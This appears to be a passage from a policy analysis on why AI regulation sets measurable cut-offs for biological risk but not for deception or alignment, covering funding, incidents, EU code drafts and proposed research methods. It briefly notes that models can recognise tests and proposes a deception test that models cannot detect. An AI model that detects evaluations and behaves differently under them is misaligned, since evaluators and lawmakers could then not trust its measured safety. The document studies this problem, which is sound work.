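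There is some evidence of this process. SecureBio, which Open Philanthropy funded, and CAIS helped create the virology test that developers now use, so advocates' concern helped produce one of the measurements that make the biological risk easier to assess.

Money can't fully explain the imbalance, because Open Philanthropy also spent heavily on alignment research, and the field still has no agreed measure. Models can recognize tests, and people disagree about whose intentions count, regardless of funding. The money spent on biology also didn't produce a good estimate of how much AI adds to the chance of an attack. It produced tests of knowledge, which are useful but measure something easier.

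An incident can also draw attention to a risk first and lead to a narrow measurement later. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI turned the exercise behind it into the simulated tests it later used on Astra.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Drafting records would be the most direct evidence of motive. The first draft of the EU's code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination and automated AI research among its main systemic risks, but neither is among the four risks named in the final version. Comments on the successive drafts could show whether people objected that those risks were impossible to test, too costly to address or outside the code's purpose. In Washington, researchers could compare the June House draft with the bills that followed the break-in to see whether the wording on loss of control changed.

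Lobbying disclosures would be of limited help in deciding between the two explanations, because federal reports show who lobbied, roughly how much they spent and which bills they discussed, but not what they said. They would also miss much of the influence of think tanks and of fellows working inside congressional offices. Emails and briefing papers would be better evidence, particularly if the same group had told legislators one thing and its funders another.

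Researchers could also code the policy texts, with two people independently recording which danger each clause covers and whether it states a quantity, a cut-off, a tester, a duty and a legal power. With several hundred clauses from different countries, researchers could check whether a new test, a burst of lobbying or an incident usually came just before a trigger became more precise. The order of events would not prove a cause, since advocates may pay for the test and lobby for the rule at the same time.

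The most useful experiment would be for outside evaluators to develop a deception test that models could not detect as a test and that predicted their behavior in ordinary use. If difficulty of measurement is the main obstacle, companies and lawmakers should then adopt a cut-off within a few years, even without a new scandal or campaign. If they praised the test but still set no cut-off, the obstacle would have to be something else, such as the consequences of failing it.
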